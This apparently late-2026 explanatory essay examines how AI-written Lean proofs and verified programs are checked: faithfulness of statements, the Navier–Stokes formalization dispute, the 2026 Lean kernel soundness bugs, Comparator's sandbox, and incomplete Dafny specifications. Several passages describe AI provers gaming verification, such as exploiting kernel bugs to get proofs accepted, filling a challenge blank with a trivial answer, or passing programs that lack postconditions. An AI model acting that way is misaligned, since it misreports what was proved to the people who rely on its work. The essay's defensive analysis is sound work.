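As translators improve, a judge's rejections also become less reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of all translations are unfaithful, 79% of the ones it rejects will be unfaithful. If only 1% are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%, and a person who reviews the rejections will mostly be reading faithful translations.

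Even so, large AI-written libraries can go badly wrong. Meta's translation of 26 textbooks contains about 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Meta also checked the translation for faithfulness, mainly by asking other AI models. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who looked at the result. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized, but a user who went through them couldn't find an accurate one. Another reported that the algebraic geometry section proved only results already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on individual books, not an audit of the whole library, but they suggest that the headline numbers mean little.

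The same problem affects benchmarks that supply the formal statements in advance. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, audited 635 published proofs by the AI provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. None contained `sorry`, and the only extra axioms were those needed to trust Lean's compiler, which eleven proofs relied on. But an automatic comparison of the formal statements with the original problems flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's items on one test set as mismatched, close to the rate that experts had found in separate work. DeepSeek's proofs of those items may be valid but prove something other than the original problem. The audit couldn't cover a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

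### Mechanical tests of a statement

Some misstatements can be caught without judging what anyone meant. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, combine AI review with two mechanical tests, which they developed while formalizing a reference work on special functions:

- The numerical check picks points from the stated domain and computes both sides of a formula. If the sides differ, the formula is wrong.
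- The vacuity check looks for empty theorems. Among other things, it replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction.

The vacuity check found an error in a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The reference work lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version instead assumed that their real parts increase. No complete list can satisfy that assumption, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The theorem was therefore about a list that doesn't exist. Its proof compiled, and every AI judge in the comparison accepted the statement.

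On three labelled collections of statements, 2% to 9% of those that passed the combined method were wrong, compared with 4% to 16% of those that passed GPT-5.5 alone. The combined method also raised more false alarms, flagging 15% to 45% of the statements labelled correct, compared with 8% to 18% for GPT-5.5. This is a reasonable trade if someone has time to look at the flagged statements. Neither mechanical test is complete. The numerical check can't handle many limits and infinite sums, and it doesn't detect when a formula holds more widely than the Lean version states.

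The numerical check also found faithful translations of false claims. One textbook statement from Zhang and colleagues' collection gives a bound on a power series that fails for the ordinary exponential function. At one step it requires a fixed constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z in the unit disk. No such constant exists, because C would have to be at least 1,000 when z is 0.001, and larger for smaller z. The Lean version reproduced the claim exactly, and all the AI judges approved it. The check flagged 41 statements in this collection that were labeled "correct". Expert review found a real defect in every one, more often in the source than in the translation.

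### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that it can, if a suitable smooth external force acts on the fluid. AI agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it in Lean.

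Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, and compare the two at two points. The first is a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To bound m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so its estimate is weaker. The second is a bound on a term involving pressure. The written proof bounds the term by one quantity, while the Lean version needs a second quantity as well. The Lean argument there also avoids a theorem that the written proof cites from the literature.

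A small example in their paper shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Revising Lean code until the kernel accepts it favors repairing a bad argument, and the kernel doesn't record the repair.

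Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatched estimates may not be a sign of trouble. The functions in the first one are smooth, so an extra derivative is always available, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker estimate. But the written lemma, with its four derivatives, has not been checked in Lean, and it should be refereed in the ordinary way before anyone uses it in other work. OpenAI describes the contents of its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, as formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers. That is fair for the main theorems, but it overstates what was checked if it is read as covering every lemma.

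Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but considers that belief close to an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself. People who study the subject from OpenAI's paper learn the written argument, which the kernel did not check.

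The formal statement needs to be checked separately. The official Navier–Stokes problem can be settled by proving any one of four alternatives. Under A and B, smooth solutions always exist, and under C and D, they can break down. OpenAI's theorems are C and D. In March 2025, Kim Morrison objected on the Lean Zulip forum to an early Lean version of the problem written by other people. Its final statement was that, for given initial data, a smooth solution exists or breaks down. If "breaks down" just means that no smooth solution exists, this has the form "P or not P", which Lean can prove in one line without any fluid dynamics. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* now lists the alternatives separately and deliberately omits a combined statement.

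Smaller choices matter too. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, another Lean version, has to specify what a rate of change means at the starting moment, since there is no earlier time. It also adds a condition on the pressure that the Clay Institute left out of its original text and later supplied as a correction.

Even a perfect Lean translation of the official problem might not capture what mathematicians wanted to know. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force. The official text allows a force in alternative C, and OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived one. Three mathematicians soon proved that the breakdown disappears without that force, so the method can't settle the case that interests experts most. The people who wrote the problem left this gap a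 quarter of a century before anyone translated the problem into Lean.

### What the impossibility result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much more general claim that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument concerns an unusual textbook whose author picks a polynomial p from a list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

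The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns x₁, …, x_k, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether such an n exists. This is true even for algorithms that can use an oracle for the halting problem (a source of correct answers about which programs eventually stop). More complex definitions make the question harder still, without limit.

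Lean does not prevent this problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Mathlib sets the least element of an empty set to 0 by default. An obvious translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem about a number that the textbook never defined.

The mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than the slogan. It shows that no translator can give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every possible text of this kind. It doesn't apply to a translator that may reply "I can't tell" or one that can ask the author. Human translators face the same difficulty, since nobody has a general method for deciding whether n exists.

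The undecidable question is whether n exists, not what the author meant. A reader can understand the definition without knowing the answer. A cautious translator could write "if n is the smallest such number, then…" and leave the question open. Bastounis and colleagues would still call this a mistranslation when there is no such n, because the original text assumes that n exists, but the translation would at least make that assumption explicit.

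A problem that can't be solved in general isn't necessarily hard in a particular case. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet people routinely prove that particular programs do. To find out whether OpenAI's theorem matches alternative C, someone has to compare two texts, which doesn't require a method for translating every statement. The twin prime example already shows that a translation can compile and still be wrong.

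### How much people still have to read

The main reply to these worries, from Miranda, is that comparing statements is much less work than checking a proof. None of the four questions in the Xena post is about whether the Lean proof follows the written one. Buzzard thinks comparing statements is usually, but not always, easy for a Lean expert. Anyone competent would spot the zeros in his version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

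Trusted libraries make it practical to check that a formal statement says what was meant. Without Mathlib's vetted definition of the zeta function, everyone reading a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have to check a definition for themselves. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a mistaken definition in Mathlib could change the meaning of every theorem built on it. But many people use these definitions to prove familiar facts, so a mistake is likely to cause problems in one of those proofs.

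There is much more to read when a statement needs ideas that the library lacks. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems, is about which features of certain geometric shapes come from polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Xena. These lines are needed only to state the conjecture and include no proof of it.

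The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is a similar case. The original proof takes up thousands of pages, and the company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof. The file containing its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines, or about 2%, contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. That is still a lot to check by hand, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

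He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. Mathematicians already believe the classification. If a slip in one definition had replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the list would omit the real one, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in too many groups, which would make the theorem easier to prove. It also helps much less with an open conjecture, where an unexpected proof could mean that the conjecture is true or that someone has stated it wrongly.

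## Can the proof checker itself be wrong?

A correct formal statement doesn't help if the kernel accepts an invalid proof of it, and people have found bugs in the kernels of many proof assistants. Until recently this seemed a minor worry for Lean users. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. Then AI models became good at finding bugs, and in the summer of 2026 they helped people find a series of them in Lean 4.

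### Why one bug is enough

Lean has a statement called `False`, which has no proof. Anyone who could prove it could prove everything else too:

```
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

It is a correct theorem that a proof of `False` yields a proof of any statement P. The theorem is harmless as long as nobody can prove `False`. If a kernel bug lets someone do so, the same theorem can be used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, its negation, and 2 + 2 = 5.

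Ordinary logic works the same way. Suppose someone has proved both that 7 is prime and that 7 is not prime. The first implies that 7 is prime or 2 + 2 = 5. The second rules out "7 is prime", which leaves 2 + 2 = 5.

If a bug in the checker allows a proof of `False`, any statement follows in one step, even on a subject unrelated to the bug. A mistake in a published paper usually harms only the results that rely on it. The proof of `False` also needs no `sorry` or extra axioms, so listing its axioms doesn't expose the problem.

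A kernel bug doesn't make earlier theorems false, though, because it affects only proofs that trigger it, and ordinary proofs rarely do. Several of the Lean bugs found in 2026 affected only programs that pass definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks them first. Mathematicians have little reason to write such programs, but a prover might write one if its only goal is to get its proof accepted.

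### The bugs of 2026

People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the part that checks proofs. Some such bugs are now tracked like security vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a fault in Rocq up to version 9.2.0 that allowed a proof of `False` without any axioms.

On July 22, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways.

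The next bug attracted much more attention. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, accepted it.

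The disproof was bogus. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel had failed to check part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report.

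Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Both explanations could be true.

After Lean 4.32.2 came out on July 28, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel. The mistakes he found required six separate fixes. Version 4.33.1, released on August 21, fixed two further soundness bugs in the kernel, as well as faults in the software the kernel runs on. Developers had to fix one of these soundness bugs twice because a copy of the faulty test remained in another file.

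Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) and the earlier announcements show how nanoda fared against most of these faults:

| Fault in Lean | Fix | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of type definitions (Collatz) | 4.32.2, July 28 | The week-old version accepted the bogus proof; the current one did not have either bug |
| Further mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | By August 1 | Caught all of them |
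| Equality test whose answer depended on earlier tests | 4.33.1, August 21 | Rejected both bogus proofs |
| Faulty test for whether a term is a statement | 4.33.1, August 21 | Accepted the bogus proof |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | 4.33.1, August 21 | Unaffected |

The last fault was outside the kernel's logic. A counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. Old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, can also give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using one of these versions. Kernels that do their arithmetic without GMP would catch the resulting errors.

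### When two checkers fail together

A second kernel catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in a thousand bogus proofs. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bogus proof in a million gets past both. If the second kernel shares a tenth of the first's mistakes, about one in ten thousand gets past both, a hundred times as many. Adding a third kernel with the same shared mistakes wouldn't lower that figure.

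Kernels can share mistakes because one copies another. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, since its code for these type definitions was translated from the official kernel's. People can also make the same mistake independently when they implement the same difficult rule.

The Kernel Arena, Lean's public testing site for proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November, including ones written in Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It tests them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Six checkers, written in five programming languages, accept the same invalid proof. One of the six, nanoclo, written in Rust, accepts two invalid proofs in all. Another, lazylean, written in C++, accepts three, including both of nanoclo's. If lazylean's three mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance that they would include both of nanoclo's would be about 1 in 1,550. The tests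 aren't a random sample of possible errors, so the exact number doesn't mean much, but the two checkers clearly don't fail independently.

The calculation with the thousand bogus proofs also assumes that nobody chooses the proofs with the checkers in mind. A prover that wants to fool both kernels can look for a bug in each and try to exploit both in one proof, as happened with Collatz. The risk then depends on how often both kernels have a usable bug at the same time. If each has one on 10% of days, independently, both have one on 1% of days. That is far worse than one in a million, although not every pair of bugs can be combined in one proof.

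It is therefore important to update checkers promptly. A user who had updated nanoda that week would have caught the false disproof. AI also makes the timing of bug discoveries in the two kernels less independent, because a model that is good at finding bugs in one is probably good at finding them in the other.

### Keeping the proof away from the checker

A dishonest Lean file doesn't need a kernel bug if it can tamper with the program that reports the result. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool that volunteers later used on the Fermat and Riemann proofs, is designed to prevent this. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement, and the prover supplies a file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then proceeds as follows:

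1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the file's code can do to the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain terms.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use, and checks that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.
4. It gives the exported proof to Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, to nanoda.

This was enough to stop an attack using Hulin's bug, because the attacker's program would never run alongside the kernel that makes the decision. It wasn't enough against the Collatz bug, which was in how the kernel handled the terms themselves, so the kernel could still accept a bad term after it was exported. With nanoda switched on, Comparator's guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct.

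The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and must not have compiled the prover's file beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the trusted statement. Comparator also can't check whether an answer is useful. Some challenges leave a blank for the prover to fill in, such as "the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___", where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A prover can instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", which makes the proof trivial. Comparator will accept this, so its documentation requires another check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge contains such a blank.

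Even when the kernel's verdict is correct, the user can also be shown a wrong one. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked with its blue check marks. The security firm had found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level function for extracting pieces of text and did not affect the kernel's soundness.

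### A kernel with its own proof

More testing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The lean4lean project had been working towards this for years, but its consistency proof didn't yet cover the kind of definition involved in the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that completing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

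On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to help with a different approach, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. The work also produced lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds complicated type definitions from a few basic ones. It catches both bogus proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the faulty equality test.

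His next attempt was con-leche, a kernel written in Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, a model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each term of the type. It assigns the empty set to `False`. A proof of `False` would have to correspond to an element of the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche cannot accept such a proof.

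This rules out a class of programming mistakes without making con-leche slower. On Mathlib, it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In the Arena, it gave no wrong answers, though it declined to judge three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Few mathematicians would worry about that assumption. The proof is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but this would matter only if the proof triggered the bug and con-leche contained a real error. Nanoda also accepts a test file in the Arena named con-leche, which is apparently an export of the kernel and its proof.

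The larger remaining risk is that the computer might not run con-leche as written. The proof about con-leche applies to its Lean code, but a compiler turns that code into machine instructions, which rely on Lean's runtime for memory and arithmetic. The August faults in memory handling and GMP were of this kind, and no proof about the checking algorithm would have found them.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm. The proof relies on Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. An error in Lean's compiler or runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a bogus proof that slips past one kernel because of such an error should fail in the other. The kernels aren't fully independent, since they use the same algorithm, depend on the same consistency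 proof, and may run on the same hardware.

Lean has shipped with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron since version 4.35.0. The command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all four, as well as with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. By default, it runs them in a sandbox. (The option to turn this off is called `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`.)

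### Should a proof assistant keep its proofs?

Some experts think Lean's design made these problems more likely. Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, made this case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), two days after the Collatz fix. He recalls a method about half a century old. Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that theorems could be values of a protected type, which only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create. Any theorem in the system must therefore have come from those rules, so the system can discard the proof steps.

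Lean stores the steps of a proof as terms so that another program can check them. Paulson considers this a waste of memory. He compares proof terms to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only for it to fail to start when the first car breaks down. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Paulson also objects to the size of Lean's kernel. Set theory and the simple type theory behind Isabelle/HOL assume very little, and Isabelle's developers derived complicated type definitions and recursive functions from those assumptions. This took years of tedious work, but a mistake in a derivation can't create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel instead has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, and the Collatz bug was in the code for those rules. Paulson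 says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, which is a verified version of HOL Light.

De Moura defends proof terms because they separate the checker from everything else. Some users had suggested restricting which programs can send definitions directly to Lean's kernel. He replied that an attacker could bypass this by writing compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, which it can do only if it receives the whole proof.

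The August findings count against Paulson's claim about independent checkers, because they show that a second kernel can stop a bogus proof, though it doesn't always do so. Nanoda rejected bogus proofs that the official kernel accepted, including both of those that exploited the faulty equality test. It did accept one, the Collatz disproof, but only because the copy was out of date. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) had promised that disagreement between independent kernels would expose bugs. The August findings don't show that this has ever happened in someone's ordinary work, since people and AI models found these bugs by looking for them.

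Paulson's point about the size of the kernel is stronger, but acting on it doesn't require giving up proof terms. Breitner's lean-inductive-models can construct any of Lean's inductive types, the kind involved in the Collatz bug, from five basic ones. Paulson recommends this sort of derivation, and here it is done in a system that keeps its proofs. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel's rules.

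For AI-written proofs, storing the terms seems worth the memory, because a skeptic can then verify the proof with a different checker. Without the stored terms, the skeptic would have to rerun the prover's own code and trust the system that runs it.

### Proofs accepted before the fixes

These bugs are no reason to discard older proofs, but a proof that passed a faulty kernel should be rechecked with a repaired one. Mathlib has been rechecked this way. In the Arena's late-November results, Lean's official kernel from version 4.35.0, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accept the full library.

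All four also accept a test named "navier-stokes-euler", apparently OpenAI's proof about fluid flow. Lean4lean rejects it, along with six other proofs that the Arena counts as valid. Acceptance by con-leche and con-ron is stronger evidence than lean4lean's rejection, because they have soundness proofs, while a rejection may only mean that a checker is incomplete.

The Fermat proof's status is less clear. Claude's agents finished it on August 17, four days before Lean 4.33.1 came out, and Anthropic announced it on September 4. Nanoda accepted the proof, but it had also accepted a bogus proof based on one of the bugs fixed between those two dates. If nanoda checked the Fermat proof before the fixes, the check can't rule out that the proof relies on that bug. It is unclear whether anyone has since rechecked the whole proof with repaired kernels.

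There is little reason to suspect it. The agents followed a known argument for a theorem that mathematicians already believed. Breitner also wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. Still, a recheck would take little work compared with producing the proof, and would settle the matter.

In October, de Moura wrote that the existing way of running external kernels didn't scale to projects as large as the Fermat proof, and that Lean needed more compact export files and a way to recheck only the parts that had changed. In November, however, con-leche checked the original Riemann proof, which had even more lines, in a few minutes on a large machine. But the projects keep growing. One repository already has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

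## How is a program proved to do what was asked?

The packet filters that Necula and Lee checked in 1996 came with proofs that they were safe to run, but a filter that discarded every packet would have passed too. To rule out such a filter, a proof has to cover the program's results. In a method that dates from the late 1960s, the programmer writes a *specification*, which states what must be true when the program starts (the *precondition*) and what must be true when it finishes (the *postcondition*). The proof shows that every run that starts with the precondition true will finish with the postcondition true.

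Tests cover only the inputs someone tries. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, and even a huge test suite covers a negligible share of them. A proof covers every input, including cases nobody thought of.

### Division by repeated subtraction

This program divides x by y by subtracting y until less than y is left. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

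```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0
  ensures x == q * y + r
  ensures 0 <= r < y
{
  q := 0;
  r := x;
  while r >= y
    invariant x == q * y + r
    invariant r >= 0
    decreases r
  {
    q := q + 1;
    r := r - y;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. For 17 ÷ 5, the pair (q, r) starts at (0, 17) and goes through (1, 12) and (2, 7) to (3, 2). The loop stops there because 2 is less than 5, so the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

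A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't check each pass separately. It uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The invariant here is x = q·y + r, with r ≥ 0. In the example, 17 equals 0·5 + 17, then 1·5 + 12, then 2·5 + 7, then 3·5 + 2.

The proof goes as follows:

1. **Start.** At first q is 0 and r is x, so q·y + r = x. The precondition says that x ≥ 0, so r ≥ 0.
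2. **Each pass.** Suppose the invariant is true before a pass. The pass changes q to q + 1 and r to r − y. Then (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + r, which is still x. The loop makes a pass only when r ≥ y, so r − y ≥ 0.
3. **End.** The loop stops when r < y. Combined with the invariant, this gives x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the postcondition.
4. **Termination.** Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r never falls below 0. The loop therefore stops after at most x passes.

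Without step 4, the proof would show only that the program's answer is right if the program finishes. If the precondition allowed y = 0, the invariant would stay true on every pass, but the loop would run forever.

Only one quotient q and remainder r can satisfy this postcondition. Suppose q′ and r′ also satisfy it. Then (q − q′)·y = r′ − r. Both remainders are at least 0 and less than y, so they differ by less than y, and the only multiple of y that small is 0. So r = r′ and q = q′. Any program that meets the specification therefore divides correctly, however it works.

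### Who proves the conditions

A verifier turns the program and its annotations into logical formulas called *verification conditions*. For step 2, the formula is roughly this: if x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0, y > 0 and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. It contains only arithmetic, with no loop or program.

Dafny gives these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula false. If the solver shows that none exist, the condition is proved. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, works the same way. Sometimes a solver can't prove a true condition, and the programmer has to add intermediate facts to help it.

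The programmer or AI model also has to find the invariant. A bad invariant can waste time but can't get a wrong program accepted. If the invariant were only r ≥ 0, for example, steps 1 and 2 would succeed, but step 3 would fail because nothing would connect q to x. Invariants can therefore come from an untrusted prover, just like tactics in Lean. Dafny also has an `assume` command, which accepts a statement without proof, much as `sorry` does, so anyone checking AI-written Dafny has to reject files that use it.

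Solvers save a lot of work but can be frustrating. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes solvers that run for hours without any sign of whether they will finish, and programmers who learn to write code the solver can handle. The user also has to trust the solver and the code that generates the conditions. According to Lean's June presentation, this makes Dafny's trusted base "vast".

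In Lean, the specification becomes a theorem about the program, and the kernel checks an explicit proof of it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Rust programs by first translating them into Lean. One example program reverses the digits of a number. Given 123, its loop moves digits from the end of one number to the end of another, going from (123, 0) through (12, 3) and (1, 32) to (0, 321). The invariant is that finishing the reversal from the current pair would give the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote a proof of about 150 lines in about two minutes. Anyone can recheck such a proof from the file alone, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus.

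### One missing condition

Suppose someone forgets to write r < y in the postcondition of the division program. The specification now asks only for x = q·y + r with r ≥ 0. The loop is no longer necessary, and this program passes:

```
{
  q := 0;
  r := x;
}
```

For 17 ÷ 5, the program returns q = 0 and r = 17. The verifier correctly accepts it, because 17 = 0·5 + 17 and 17 ≥ 0. The proof is valid for every input, but the program is useless. The original program also passes, so the verifier's result doesn't distinguish between them.

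A specification is called *incomplete* when it admits wrong results (a different sense from the completeness of a checker). Experts write incomplete specifications too. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications, programs and Verus proofs. After people had reviewed the specifications, the researchers turned most of the postconditions into runnable code and tested them on wrong outputs, many of which came from programs with deliberately introduced bugs. The tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions.

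One of these was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for each if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't require each result to be either −1 or non-negative. The same kind of test would expose the mistake in the division example, by checking whether the postcondition rejects q = 0 and r = 17 for 17 ÷ 5. So ordinary tests are still useful for checking a specification, though they can only catch the kinds of wrong output that someone tries.

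Sometimes a program has no postcondition at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method for generating Dafny code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on a set of simple programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Dafny still had to prove that these programs terminate and don't do anything illegal, such as reading past the end of an array, but not that they return the right results. The examples in the model's prompt had no postconditions either, so it wasn't necessarily cheating. But someone who heard that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" would probably assume that Dafny had proved much more than it did.

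### How well models write verified code

Scores on these tasks depend heavily on whether the model has to write only the proof, the program and the proof, or the specification as well.

Scores from 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models for programs that provably meet them. Models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. On Verina's 189 Lean tasks, the best score in the original 2025 paper was 4.9%. CLEVER also asked models to write the specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference version, and the best systems completed one of its 161 Lean tasks.

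In May 2026, proofs still looked like the main obstacle. GPT-5.5 had the best overall results on VeriContest, with one attempt at each task:

| What the model had to write | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Program, from an English description | 97.5% |
| Specification, from an English description | 57.2% |
| Proof, for a given specification and program | 13.8% |
| All three, from an English description | 6.8% |

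Allowing the model only one attempt was part of the problem. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times in response to Verus's error messages.

By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had restated the 1,007 specifications then in VeriContest as 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them in about 35 hours. The agents could submit each proof up to 40 times, but 71% of the proofs passed the first time and none needed more than seven submissions. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

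This result can't be compared directly with the 13.8%, because the model was newer, had more attempts, and worked in Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Such exposure explains the Lean results less easily, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. A remembered Verus proof could still have suggested an invariant.

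The benchmark supplied the specifications, but restating them for Lean could have introduced mistakes. Tests confirmed 658 of the restated versions. An AI agent reviewed most of the others and a sample of the remaining 178, and found no errors.

Other benchmarks that supply the specification are also close to being solved. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to prove or disprove all 189 Verina tasks. Disproofs count because some programs in Verina don't meet their specifications. An earlier system from Harmonic had proved 160 of the tasks and disproved 23.

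Ganguly and colleagues then created a harder test. One AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming problems, and another wrote statements about the Lean translations of those programs. Given 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 52.7% of 2,000 sampled statements. The rest may include both false statements and true ones it couldn't prove in that time.

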